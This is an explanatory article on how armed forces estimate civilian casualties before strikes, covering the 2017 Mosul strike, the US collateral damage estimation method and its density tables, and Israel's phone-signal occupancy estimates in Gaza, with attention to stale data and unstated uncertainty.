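# Automated estimates of civilian harm in war: outdated data, population movement and honest uncertainty

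## What a civilian harm estimate is and how armed forces use it

A civilian harm estimate is a forecast of how many civilians an attack will kill or injure. Military analysts make it before the attack, usually an air strike, from what they know about the weapon, the building and the people likely to be nearby. The United States, France and other NATO members follow a written procedure, which the US military calls collateral damage estimation, and software now does part of the work. An automated estimator is software that calculates the forecast, or the number of people present, from stored data and signals. The forecast matters legally because a commander may attack a military target knowing that civilians will probably die, but whether the attack is lawful depends partly on how much harm the commander expects.

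A strike in the Iraqi city of Mosul shows what can depend on a civilian harm estimate. On the morning of 17 March 2017, Iraqi soldiers advancing through the al-Jadidah district came under fire from two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a house. Their commanders asked the US-led coalition for help, and at 8:24 an aircraft dropped one 500-pound guided bomb through the roof. Isler (2017), the US Air Force general in charge of the inquiry, reconstructed the events in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*. Islamic State fighters had driven families out of their homes in the district, and a well-known neighbour had invited the displaced into this house. Between 101 and 137 of them were sheltering on the lower floors. The bomb set off explosives that the fighters had stored in the building, which Isler estimated at more than four times the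 bomb's own charge, and the house collapsed. Isler counted 105 dead civilians, 101 inside and four next door.

Neither coalition nor Iraqi forces knew that anyone was sheltering there, according to the coalition's command, CJTF-OIR (2017). Iraqi soldiers had watched the sector for three days and had seen no civilians go in. The strike's planners also checked the location against what Isler calls "historical civilian population reporting", or older information about who lived there.

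### Present, expected to die, counted dead

Discussions of such a strike involve three numbers that people often confuse: the number of civilians present, the number planners expect the strike to kill, and the number investigators later count as killed.

In Mosul, planners assumed that no one, or almost no one, was present. Isler's later range of 101 to 137 people relies heavily on the death toll. The lower figure is the number of dead on the lower floors, and the upper figure adds 36 people whom witnesses and reporters placed at the building but whose fate he could not establish.

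In the simplest case, the expected number of deaths is the number of people present multiplied by the chance that the weapon kills each of them. If a record lists 10 people in a house that now holds 60, and the bomb gives each a 30 per cent chance of dying, the forecast is 3 deaths when it should be 18. Any error in the headcount changes the forecast by the same proportion.

A correct headcount does not guarantee a correct forecast. Engineers calculated after the Mosul strike that the bomb alone should have damaged at most 16 to 20 per cent of the building, at the front of the second floor. If the planners had known of 120 people downstairs and had given each a one-in-fifty chance of dying (an invented figure), they would have expected between two and three deaths. The hidden explosives, which they also did not know about, account for most of the remaining gap between that forecast and the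 actual toll. Knowing about the 120 people might well have stopped the strike anyway, because commanders sometimes work under rules that depend only on whether civilians are present. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) cites a 2010 directive to NATO-led forces in Afghanistan that required commanders to establish that no civilians were present before approving a strike. For its air campaign in Libya, NATO instead set a limit of zero expected civilian deaths. Both rules were policy choices stricter than the law.

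The count of the dead is often uncertain, though it looks like the firmest of the three figures. Airwars (2022), a group that records reports of civilian harm, lists several early tolls for the Mosul strike. The Iraqi military reported 61 killed, while Iraqi civil defence workers at the scene reported at least 137 bodies. Other reports ranged from 230 to as many as 520. Anyone checking a forecast against the actual toll first has to decide which of these counts to believe.

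### Why the law cares about the forecast

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for the conduct of war, allows attacks only on military targets. Two further rules make forecasts of civilian harm important. The first is proportionality. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the Protocol, but customary law can bind states that have not joined a treaty. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, conclude that state practice has made the rule customary law in both international and civil wars.

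No formula can determine from expected deaths whether civilian harm would be excessive, because commanders have to weigh that harm against military advantage and the two share no common unit. Gillard describes "excessive" as a wide standard but not an indeterminate one. Civilian harm includes deaths, injury, disease and damage to civilian property, as well as foreseeable knock-on effects, such as a hospital losing power. An estimator that forecasts only deaths therefore covers part of what a commander has to weigh.

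The second rule is precaution. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. According to *Principles and rules of international humanitarian law* (2020), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the ban on disproportionate attacks is absolute, whereas the duty of precaution extends to what is feasible. Planners also use forecasts to follow this rule, because choosing between two bombs, or between striking at noon and at midnight, requires a forecast for each option.

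Both rules concern what commanders can expect before an attack. Gisel, in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, a record of a 2016 meeting of experts, stresses that commanders decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and that nobody should judge them with hindsight. Isler found the Mosul strike lawful because the officer who approved it did not know about the civilians and, in Isler's view, could not have predicted their presence. A commander who expected an attack on two snipers to kill a hundred civilians and went ahead would have broken the proportionality rule even if, by luck, the attack killed nobody.

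This raises the worry that a force that never looks for civilians will never expect much harm. Gillard answers that the law also requires armed forces to look. They should have a system for gathering information on where civilians are, how densely they live, how their movements differ between day and night, and how buildings are constructed. They should also review strikes afterwards, because what they learn about actual harm becomes available information for the next decision. How much they must gather depends on their means and time, and a planner supporting soldiers under fire has little of either. The Mosul strike was the sixth of 81 in support of the Iraqi advance that day.

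That may only partly excuse the Mosul forecast. Isler's conclusion is persuasive for the house, which observers had watched without seeing anyone enter, but weaker for the district. Coalition surveillance had shown Islamic State fighters expelling families from their homes, so the planners had reason to think that older reports of who lived where were out of date, even if they did not know where the families had gone.

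### Who makes the estimate and who approves the strike

Several people contributed to the Mosul decision. Iraqi observers spotted the snipers, and their battalion and brigade commanders endorsed the request for a strike. An Iraqi air controller developed the request with coalition advisers. In Erbil, about 80 kilometres away, the staff of a coalition strike cell assessed the surroundings, and weapons specialists proposed a bomb and a fuse. One officer, the target engagement authority, then approved the strike. Isler's summary does not include the number of civilian deaths this officer expected.

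In the United States, the governing document is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), whose later version is classified. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Defense Daily that the method is a deliberate process carried out by trained analysts, who may use software to help, and is not an algorithm or a computer program. An August 2026 Joint Chiefs of Staff syllabus for training in the method lists lectures, practical exercises, reference tables and a casualty estimation worksheet.

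France's public doctrine links the estimate to the rank of the officer who approves the strike. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), issued by the French forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE) and compatible with the US and NATO method, describes a process in which analysts work through up to five levels. At the first four, they look for a combination of distance, weapon and fuse that keeps the risk to civilians below a ceiling set by the high command, such as 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent. If they cannot find one, they estimate casualties at the fifth level. Each level up requires a more senior officer to approve the strike. The estimate itself does not authorise or forbid the strike. Some armed forces have also used a casualty cut-off, a number of expected civilian casualties above which a higher authority must decide. Where a cut-off applies, an estimate that is too low misleads the officer who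 receives it and may also leave the decision to someone too junior.

CICDE acknowledges that the method cannot account for civilians who suddenly appear near the target. An analyst will also miss people who are already indoors, as those in the Mosul house were, if no record or observer places them there.

The IDF, Israel's military, states that operational commanders, not analysts and "certainly not technological tools", approve its strikes and assess each one individually. The statement does not cover where the expected number of civilians came from or how far the commander could question it, which is where software matters most.

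### Software that counts people and software that picks targets

Military decision support systems may propose targets, calculate expected collateral damage or suggest a course of action (Wolf, 2025, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*). Public debate tends to conflate these functions, particularly when discussing Gaza. Of the four Israeli tools that Human Rights Watch (2024) examined there, only one bears directly on how many civilians are in a place. It tracks mobile phones to monitor evacuation from parts of northern Gaza. The Gospel lists buildings to attack, Lavender rates people by their suspected ties to armed groups, and Where's Daddy? reportedly alerts operators when a listed person arrives home.

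A tool like Lavender can mistakenly make a civilian a target, while an estimator can get the number of bystanders wrong even when the target is genuine. The term "automated estimator" covers only the software that counts or forecasts bystanders.

Errors in identifying targets can also lower the estimate of civilian harm. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an invented but technically realistic story, follows an army that tracks phones entering a disused community centre. Software later classifies four people loading trucks there as military-aged males. An analyst who mistakes them for fighters also leaves them out of the civilian count, which lowers the harm estimate even though the estimator hasn't changed.

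Some newer tools try to improve the count. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the US research organisation CNA, proposes software that would alert operators to people passing near a target, and software that would compare the images behind an estimate with newer ones to catch changes. Palantir, a US software company, already offers something close to the first. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, its engineers say that Target Workbench, their program for planners, can flag civilians whom users might miss, and that users confirm or reject each detection. The evidence here is a proposal and a vendor's description, and the tools depend on detecting people or visible changes. A camera can detect very little when families are already indoors, as in Mosul.

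Other tools model the strike itself. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, describes machine-learning systems that estimate the probability of harm from urban density, the location of infrastructure and different strike scenarios, though armed forces publish little about how these systems work. Geairon grants that such models can reveal effects that a hurried planner would miss. The danger is that the data omit things such as improvised repairs and informal routes. The commander cannot foresee harm that the model does not represent, and the precise-looking output does not show that anything is missing.

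### The vocabulary of a wrong number

Two terms from statistics describe how such omissions arise. Stale data are records that were once right but no longer describe the place or the people, such as the old address of a friend who has moved. Distribution shift is a change between the conditions in which a model was built and those in which it is used. A baker who predicts Saturday's sales from fifty ordinary Saturdays will run out of bread on the day of the town festival, even though every past figure is accurate. War brings both problems at once, and the shift takes several forms as people flee, gather and lose phone service.

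A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know. Israel's model of Gaza used active phones as a proxy for people. To estimate the number of people from phone activity, an analyst needs a prewar baseline, meaning population or phone-use figures from before the war to compare with later readings. An outdated baseline can make the estimate wrong, just as a school can miscalculate attendance by dividing today's headcount by September's roll if pupils have since joined or left.

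A point estimate is a single number, such as a timetable listing a bus at 8:10. A range gives a lower and an upper limit, and it is more informative with a probability attached, as in "the bus comes between 8:05 and 8:25 on nine days out of ten."

The difference matters most when harm is unlikely but large. Suppose one strike is nearly certain to kill two civilians, and another would hit a house that is probably empty but has a one-in-fifty chance of holding a hundred people, all of whom would die. Both strikes kill two civilians on average, so their point estimates are the same. Even a range can miss the difference. For the second strike, a range covering 90 per cent of outcomes runs from zero to zero, and it would have to cover something like 99 per cent to include the hundred deaths.

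## How the United States calculates expected civilian casualties

The published US method ends in a point estimate of civilian casualties, but analysts may not need to calculate one. They first try to show that no home, school or other civilian place is close enough to the target to face serious danger. If they succeed, they don't calculate how many people are nearby. The fullest public account of the method is instruction 3160.01B, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in December 2015 for official use only.

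In February 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff merged earlier directives on collateral damage and no-strike lists into one document, which they revised in 2012 and 2015. The latest known version after the classified 3160.01C is 3160.01E, dated 31 July 2024, which appears in the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026). The school trains American analysts in collateral damage estimation, and NATO, Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands run courses from the same material.

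The public syllabus shows that the method still has the same outline. Students still learn five levels, and the practical exam allows them 90 minutes with an electronic worksheet or 105 by hand with a calculator. The syllabus does not give the numbers used in each step, so the figures below describe the method as it stood in 2015.

### Five levels, and a headcount only at the last

The analyst first checks that someone has positively identified the target and that the rules of the operation allow an attack on it. The analyst then looks up a distance in a reference table and marks that distance around the target. The Joint Chiefs call this distance the collateral effects radius. Inside it, the danger to civilians or their buildings is above the method's limit.

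If the circle contains no civilian building or gathering place, the analyst rates the risk "low" and stops, and the commander may strike under the conditions attached to that assessment level. Otherwise, the analyst rates the risk "high" and moves up a level. Each level from 1 to 4 narrows the choice of weapon and fuse, which usually shrinks the circle.

A "low" call is therefore based on distance and does not mean that the analyst expects no casualties. At Levels 1 to 3, the edge of the circle marks the point where a person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. If fifty people stood just beyond the edge and each faced an 8 per cent chance, four of them would be seriously wounded on average, and the call would still be "low". The real risk should usually be smaller, because the Joint Chiefs allow for the weapon's inaccuracy when they set the radius and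 then round the radius up.

Level 4 tests for damage to buildings instead of wounds to people. The chance of blast damage to the structure of a neighbouring building must be less than 1 per cent. This test assumes that civilians are indoors and would be hurt by collapsing walls. The Joint Chiefs defend the assumption because, they say, nobody can accurately predict where people in the street will be.

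The United States estimates casualties only at Level 5. A case reaches that level when no permitted weapon keeps civilian buildings outside the circle. A case also reaches Level 5 when an outdoor place such as a park lies inside the Level 3 circle, when the target has both a military and a civilian use (which the Joint Chiefs call dual-use), or when the enemy has forced or tricked civilians into acting as human shields. Voluntary shields do not count, because the United States treats them as taking part in the fighting.

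The worksheet covers people in neighbouring buildings and in dual-use targets. If planners judge a target to be wholly military, they don't count its occupants unless intelligence shows that the enemy is using civilians there as shields. If analysts had classed the Mosul house as wholly military, they would have left out the families on its lower floors. If they had classed it as dual-use without knowing about the families, they would have entered the standard figure for a house, which would almost certainly have been far below a hundred.

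### The formula

For each affected building, the Joint Chiefs of Staff give this calculation:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The analyst multiplies the building's length, width and number of floors to get its total area, then estimates, to the nearest 5 per cent, how much of it lies inside the circle. The population density is the assumed number of people per 1,000 square feet. The casualty factor is the share of those people likely to become casualties, and is either 1.0 or 0.25. It is 1.0 for people in the open, and for people indoors if any part of their building reaches into the inner half of the circle. It is 0.25 if the building touches only the outer half. For a dual-use target it is always 1.0.

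For example, a hypothetical block of flats beside a target measures 100 feet by 40 and has three floors, so its total area is 12,000 square feet. Half of the building lies inside the circle, so the affected area is 6,000 square feet. At a density of 3 people per 1,000 square feet, the analyst assumes that 18 people are in the affected part. The estimate is 18 casualties with a factor of 1.0, or 4.5 with a factor of 0.25, which the analyst rounds up to 5.

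| People per 1,000 square feet | People in the affected part | Estimate with factor 1.0 | Estimate with factor 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 18 | 5 |
| 9 | 54 | 54 | 14 |

The second row shows the same building after the number of people in it has tripled. An analyst can measure the area on a recent photograph and take the casualty factor from a rule. Population density is the only term that describes people, and nobody can measure it from above.

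The casualty factor is also crude because it changes abruptly, while the danger from a real explosion falls gradually with distance. If one corner of the building crosses into the inner half of the circle, the estimate quadruples, so two nearly identical cases can get very different estimates.

The analyst adds up the results for every affected building, any known human shields and any casualties that specialist agencies expect from chemical leaks or floods, then rounds the total up to a whole number. Rounding up is cautious, but it adds less than one person, so it cannot correct for an estimate of 18 people in a block that holds 54.

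The result also includes more than deaths, because the Joint Chiefs' glossary defines a casualty as someone dead, missing, ill or injured. If a third of the casualties in the invented block died, an accurate estimate of 18 would correspond to six deaths. Comparing a US casualty estimate with a list of the dead without allowing for this difference makes the method look more cautious than it is.

### Where the density figure comes from

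Analysts look up the population density in a table that lists more than twenty types of building, with separate columns for day, night and "episodic events", such as a religious holiday. The published version has no density figures filled in. The table separates family homes by wealth and setting, with one row for "lower class and slum" housing in towns and another for poor rural homes. Schools, hospitals, restaurants and warehouses each have their own row.

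Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre in Tennessee, produces the tables. Each regional military command tells Oak Ridge which tables it needs most and is responsible for those covering its region. A command may use several tables for one country if crowding varies widely within it.

The figures reflect what the Joint Chiefs call "socialized cultural norms", meaning what people in that country ordinarily do in such a building at that hour. A daytime figure for flats would normally allow for adults being at work and children at school. The Joint Chiefs also base the figures on "standard maximum population densities" for each activity, which should push estimates upward in normal times and is a real safeguard. But the maximum for a school assumes that people are using it as a school, so it does not account for families sleeping in the classrooms.

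Analysts should replace the table's figure when they have a better one from a commander on the ground or from "pattern of life" observation, which means watching a place long enough to learn who comes and goes. The Joint Chiefs consider the refined estimate valid only while the observation is current. Such refinement is the best answer to the criticism that the method relies on old averages, and it works well where forces have time and a clear view. It works less well when people stay indoors, as they did in Mosul.

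The instruction's rules for makeshift shelter are more worrying. Analysts must count tents, but if they cannot observe who uses them, they apply the density for poor rural homes. If that density were 5 people per 1,000 square feet, the method would assume one person in a 200-square-foot tent, even if a family of six lived there. Analysts may also leave out structures that are "clearly uninhabitable". The Joint Chiefs' examples include dilapidated shacks and buildings without a roof, but after months of bombing some families may have nowhere else to go.

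The Joint Chiefs of Staff are stricter about the age of images than about the age of population figures. Images behind an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if a senior commander agrees and nothing suggests that the area has changed. An analyst without recent images must tell the commander about the added risk. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs told commands to keep their population density tables current but set no number of days, and the 2015 list of the commands' duties mentions only setting priorities with Oak Ridge. The blank density table has a space for the region or country where it is valid but none for a date.

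Marc Garlasco, who selected targets for the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team had used historical census figures. He was sure the data were very old and had given the models "a built-in bias". His team's work predated the 2015 instruction, and he hoped the Pentagon's sources had since improved.

### Error terms for the bomb and none for the people

The method handles uncertainty about where a bomb will land with some care. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use two measures. One is the radius around the aiming point within which 90 per cent of weapons should land, known as CE90. The other, TLE90, is the radius around the target's recorded coordinates that contains its true position 90 per cent of the time. They combine the two into a total error:

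TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

If the weapon's error is 6 metres and the location error is 8, the combined error is 10 metres. The specialists who compile the reference tables add this to the reach of the explosion. For guided weapons, they assume the least accurate guidance system that fits the warhead. A less accurate weapon therefore gets a wider circle, which may include more buildings. The tables already include this caution, so the analyst does not have to add it.

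Each building gets one population density for the day, one for the night and one for special events, and each calculation produces a single number. There is no population equivalent of CE90, such as a density that the actual density would stay below nine times out of ten. The "standard maximum" may have been meant to serve this purpose, but the Joint Chiefs attach no probability to it.

The US methodology states that "no precise means exists to predict noncombatant demographics" and that analysts must never present a Level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count". It also requires analysts to brief the commander on the errors and uncertainties of the techniques used to reduce damage, such as burying the warhead before it explodes. These warnings are sensible, but they do not change an estimate of 18, and under the 2015 rules that number, without its uncertainty, decided who had to approve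 the strike.

Oak Ridge has some of the missing information. Its own system for building occupancy covers more than fifty types of building and uses the same unit, people per 1,000 square feet, and the same day, night and event periods. For a museum, researchers might start with an expert guess and revise it with published figures on annual visitors, staff, opening hours and the length of a typical visit. The system then reports low, middle and high values, below which 10, 50 and 90 per cent of cases should fall.

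The gap between these values can be large. For schools in Tokyo during the day, after the researchers entered data on 68 schools, the low value was close to zero, the middle value about 1 person per 1,000 square feet and the high value about 15. A worksheet with one cell for density can hold only one of these values, and in a school with 6,000 affected square feet and a casualty factor of 1.0, the middle value gives 6 casualties and the high value gives 90.

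Much less is known about how accurate even these ranges are. Oak Ridge tested its figures in Shoto, a small and wealthy district of Tokyo, where the official register listed 1,414 residents. That number fell between the system's low and middle estimates for the district's homes. The result is reassuring, but Shoto was an unusually easy place to test because it had a current register and street-level photographs of nearly every building. The researchers had no comparable record of how many people were in shops, theatres and offices at a given hour.

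They also set no rule for weighing a two-year-old record against a two-week-old one, and relied on case-by-case judgement. For homes, they added no further uncertainty to the low, middle and high values, reasoning that a census already captures how household and dwelling sizes vary. That is defensible in peacetime, but during a war it is uncertain whether the households in the census still live there.

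### What the method leaves out

Analysts do not count civilians whose presence they cannot predict with reasonable certainty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the examples of cars passing on a road and people walking down the street. The Level 5 estimate should include foreseeable crowds, such as rush-hour traffic or a parade.

The method leaves out random passers-by on the grounds that any number would be a guess, but leaving them out amounts to guessing zero. If a street has four people inside the circle on average, the expected number is four, even though the analyst cannot know who or how many will be there when the bomb lands. The method already uses such averages for shops and restaurants, whose customers are just as anonymous.

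The estimate also leaves out secondary explosions, such as those from a hidden weapons store or a military fuel tank. The Joint Chiefs hold that nobody can consistently measure or predict the damage these cause, and they ask commanders only to bear the risk in mind. The explosion that brought down the Mosul house falls under this exclusion. The method also assumes that the weapon works as designed, so it does not account for a bomb with a broken guidance system.

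The 2015 instruction requires no formal estimate for direct fire from tanks and machine guns, or for aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres. When time is short, an air controller, a forward observer or an aircrew may make a "field" estimate, usually by word of mouth. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the method and normally do not allow it to include Level 4 analysis. The method does not restrict a commander's right of self-defence when troops are under fire.

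According to a footnote in the instruction, feedback from operations indicated that most incidents of collateral damage came from misidentified targets. When planners are wrong about what a building is, as in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, even a perfect population density table cannot help, because they estimate casualties only after identifying the target.

### The casualty cut-off

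In the 2015 method, the analyst compares the Level 5 estimates with the casualty cut-off for the operation. If any of the day, night or event estimates is at or below the cut-off, the call is "low", and the analyst adds a timing restriction if needed. If every estimate is above the cut-off, the call is "high", and the strike needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they have delegated that power. A final call can be "high" only at Level 5.

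The density table can therefore affect the hour of an attack as well as whether it needs higher approval. The invented block of flats has 3 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 1 during the day, which gives estimates of 18 casualties at night and 6 by day. With a cut-off of 10, the analyst writes "Day attack only" and the strike goes ahead without higher approval. But if displaced families have moved in and stay inside all day, raising the density to 9, a midday strike puts 54 people at risk.

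Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that the cut-off grew out of a missed opportunity to strike the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found Omar outside his house. A military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around him might be civilians. Gersten's team believed they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set acceptable numbers of civilian casualties in advance, so that commanders would not have to argue each case with lawyers while the target escaped.

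The limit for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30 civilian casualties. By 2011 the military was using the formal term "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" for this limit. In the campaign against Islamic State, the limit was zero for most targets until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. The limit depended on the target's importance. Gersten gives 30 for Osama bin Laden and zero as typical for a low-level commander.

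Strikes above the cut-off could still go ahead if a more senior officer approved them. When Gersten needed to go up to 14 or 15 expected civilian casualties, he would sometimes wake General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, who approved "100 times out of 100". By this account, the rule made a senior officer hear the estimate but seldom if ever changed the outcome. This is one officer's recollection, and it leaves out strikes that planners redesigned or dropped to avoid asking for approval.

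The Pentagon stopped using cut-offs in 2018 and removed them from the method in version 3160.01C. Its spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful". David Deptula, a retired general who helped plan the 1991 air war against Iraq, argued that the zero limit went well beyond what the law requires and, by slowing the campaign against Islamic State, gave the group more time to commit atrocities.

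Chris Woods, director of Airwars, said that cut-offs made commanders think about people they would never meet, and that civilians fared better when the cut-off was low. He called the evidence strong but gave no figures. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch valued the cut-off because it forced a conversation, before a campaign began, about how much harm was acceptable. Garlasco was unimpressed because comparing an estimate with a limit achieves little if nobody can trust the estimate.

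Garlasco's objection is persuasive for high cut-offs but much less so for a cut-off of zero. Because analysts round up, any affected building with a density above zero produces an estimate of at least 1. A strike with a true expected toll of 40 casualties therefore exceeds a cut-off of zero even if the table understates the density by a factor of three. With a cut-off of 15, the same error lowers the estimate to 14 and the strike passes. The zero cut-off fails only when the table gives a density of zero or an observer reports that nobody is there, as happened in Mosul. The arithmetic therefore gives some support to Woods's preference for low numbers, whatever the field evidence shows.

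Commanders presumably still receive an estimate, since the Joint Targeting School still teaches the worksheet. Because the later versions are not public, outsiders cannot tell what now separates "low" from "high" at Level 5, or what number sends a decision up the chain of command.

The Pentagon says the wider method is rigorous and regularly updated with analysis of weapons and strikes. The supporting software includes the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, which absorbed an older program called DCiDE and automated more of the process. The Pentagon sees no need for statistics on how well this software performs. Howard justified this in Defense Daily by saying that civilian casualties depend on the enemy's conduct and the circumstances of each operation, so it is generally impractical to isolate the effect of one tool.

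He has a point if the aim is to work out how many lives a program has saved. Larry Lewis of CNA, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, wanted the Pentagon to do something simpler and compare predicted casualties with actual ones, because the two differed in the cases he had seen. Investigators could do this without isolating the software's contribution, but they would still have to find out how many people died, which is difficult. Garlasco noted that the comparison could also help the military, since estimates that are too high prevent strikes that would do little harm.

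Garlasco also wanted better numbers for the formula. He had been working with an American university on tools for the Pentagon, including one that would combine data from many mobile phones to show when people were in an area planners meant to strike.

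## How Israel used phone signals to estimate who remained in Gaza's buildings

The US density tables assume that people use a building much as they do in ordinary times. In Gaza that assumption failed within a week of the war's start. On 13 October 2023 Israel's military, the IDF, ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. Although many left, many others stayed, so officers planning air strikes used mobile phone signals to estimate how many people remained in a particular building.

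The published US worksheet adjusts for people leaving only if someone has observed the place recently. The Israeli model adjusts for departures even without a recent observation, which makes it better than a fixed table in that respect. But it measures departures across a whole neighbourhood and applies the average to a single house.

Officers showed parts of the system to journalists in the first weeks of the war. Since then, soldiers and intelligence officers have described it anonymously, human rights researchers have found what looks like related data on a military website, and the IDF has replied to some of the criticism. These accounts broadly agree on how the estimates were calculated, but differ on how often the calculation was the only check on who was inside a building.

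### From phones in a sector to people in a building

The clearest description of the steps is in Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis that draws on press reports. The IDF had long divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks. Software estimates the number of active phones in each sector from the signals that reach mobile phone towers. The IDF compares phone and Wi-Fi use with the prewar baseline to get the share of residents who are still there. Intelligence officers then assume that every building has emptied at the same rate as its sector:

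share remaining = phones active now ÷ phones active before the war

people in the building = prewar residents × share remaining

If a sector had 2,000 active phones before the war and has 1,000 now, the share remaining is one half, so the model estimates five people in a building that used to house ten. *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty in order to bomb*, a June 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, gives an example with a larger drop. If the software estimates that 80 per cent of a neighbourhood has left, it cuts the expected casualties in each house by 80 per cent, so a house of ten is counted as holding two people.

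Gaza had more than two million people, so the average sector held at least 3,200, all covered by a single estimate of the share who remained. The IDF was tracking over a million phones in October 2023, according to press accounts that Human Rights Watch collected. Gaza's telecommunications ministry had counted 1,041,198 active subscriptions before the war, so the system seems to have covered nearly every phone, or roughly one for every two people. Analysts don't need to know that ratio because they compare the number of phones in a sector with the number there earlier. This method works only if people without phones leave at the same rate as people with them.

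In December 2024, The Washington Post published a soldier's account of a cruder version of this method. The soldier's unit had orders to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Its formula divided the number of people in a district, based on a count of phones connected to a nearby tower, by the number thought to live there. The Post does not report whether the software first converted the phone count into an estimate of people. If it used the raw count, a district of 4,000 people with 2,000 phones would have looked half empty on an ordinary day before the war. The soldier objected that the method ignored switched-off phones, flat batteries and children too young to own a phone. The objection about children is much more serious if the software used raw counts.

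The same software displayed its result as a traffic light, which turned green when a building's estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less. Analysts could then pass the building to a commander, who decided whether to bomb it. Because the threshold was a percentage, the number of people at risk in a green building depended on how many had lived there. A house with 2 of its 8 residents remaining and a tower with 50 of its 200 remaining would both show green.

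The estimate of how many people remained mattered because commanders worked under limits on civilian deaths. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a summary of a New York Times investigation of December 2024, reported that mid-ranking officers gained the authority to strike targets where up to 20 civilians risked being killed. The earlier limits had ranged from zero to five, according to another summary, Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7* (2024). If a strike would kill everyone in a building with 60 prewar residents, and 30 per cent of the sector's residents are estimated to remain, the expected toll is 18 and a mid-ranking officer can approve the strike. At 40 per cent it is 24 and the decision goes higher. A small change in a neighbourhood average could therefore have the same effect as a change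 in the density figure on the US worksheet.

### Drone footage and the control room

Two people familiar with the system told The Washington Post that the IDF's software also applied image recognition to drone footage and combined the results with phone data to count the civilians in an area. A mobile app called Map It gave soldiers real-time estimates of potential civilian casualties in an area that people had evacuated.

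The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) describes a control room on a base in Beersheba where data analysts, lawyers and Arabic translators worked below screens of high-resolution drone footage. They used leaflets, calls and texts to tell Gazans where to go. Their map showed zones in green where up to 75 per cent of residents had fled. Blue zones, all in the south, held up to three times their normal population. The system could therefore register arrivals as well as departures, at least for whole zones. On the evening of the Post's visit, a near-total communications blackout hit Gaza. During a blackout, a phone count cannot distinguish people who have left from people whose phones have lost service.

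According to Israel Hayom's summary, The New York Times found that phone-based models had replaced the detailed surveillance of earlier campaigns. This finding and the reports of drone footage may both be true. Drone footage can be used to count people in streets, courtyards and tents, which helps with the total for an area, but it cannot show a family that stays indoors. Learning how many people live in one house takes long observation of that house, and the Times's finding is about a shortage of such observation. Neither of the Post's two sources described drones watching each building before a strike.

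The system may also be coarse because of its original purpose. Officers told reporters in October 2023 that the map informed what forces could do in a place and which weapons they would use there. The share of residents remaining in a neighbourhood is a reasonable guide to whether tanks should enter a crowded district, but a much poorer guide to whether one house is empty.

### Population figures in a website's source code

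In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what may be some of the data behind the system in the source code of a public IDF website that gave Gazans evacuation information. The code, apparently by mistake, contained data for each of the 620 blocks, including population numbers, civilian movements, the presence of Israeli troops, a running total of attacks and the surnames of the largest extended families.

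The population numbers were consistent with census data about ten years old. Just Security points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's present population had not been born a decade ago. An old census would distort the formula's other term, the number of prewar residents, if the IDF took that number from it. The share remaining would not be affected if analysts calculated it by comparing current phone counts with prewar ones. The distortion is only a possibility, because neither Just Security nor +972 Magazine identifies the source of the resident count for each building.

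Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm where the data came from or what the IDF used it for. The evacuation system may also have had other sources. The organisation also could not document when and where the military used its digital tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. The evidence for a link is that the number of blocks and the type of information match what journalists had described, and the troop positions match mid-November 2023, when Israeli forces held most of the north but had not entered Khan Younis. Evacuees would not have needed a running total of attacks, so the file very probably came from an internal system. This does not show which population figure an officer saw when approving a strike.

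Human Rights Watch also objects that triangulation, which estimates a phone's position from the towers it can reach, is too imprecise to inform military decisions. This objection is strongest where the military uses a phone to place one person in one house. Counting phones over several city blocks requires less precision, since an error of a hundred metres often leaves the phone in the same sector. The organisation's other technical objection, which applies at any scale, is that Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, the only power station had run out of fuel, and strikes had damaged much of the phone network.

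### Homes recorded as empty

The most serious evidence that the estimates were wrong comes from two anonymous intelligence sources. They told +972 Magazine that in May 2025 they noticed the army was bombing homes and killing families while its internal records listed the homes as empty or nearly empty. The records marked areas green when 0 to 20 per cent of the population remained. One source checked the evacuation tables for part of Khan Younis and found all of it green, although the source said it "clearly wasn't" empty. The same source called the algorithms behind the occupancy estimates "incredibly crappy".

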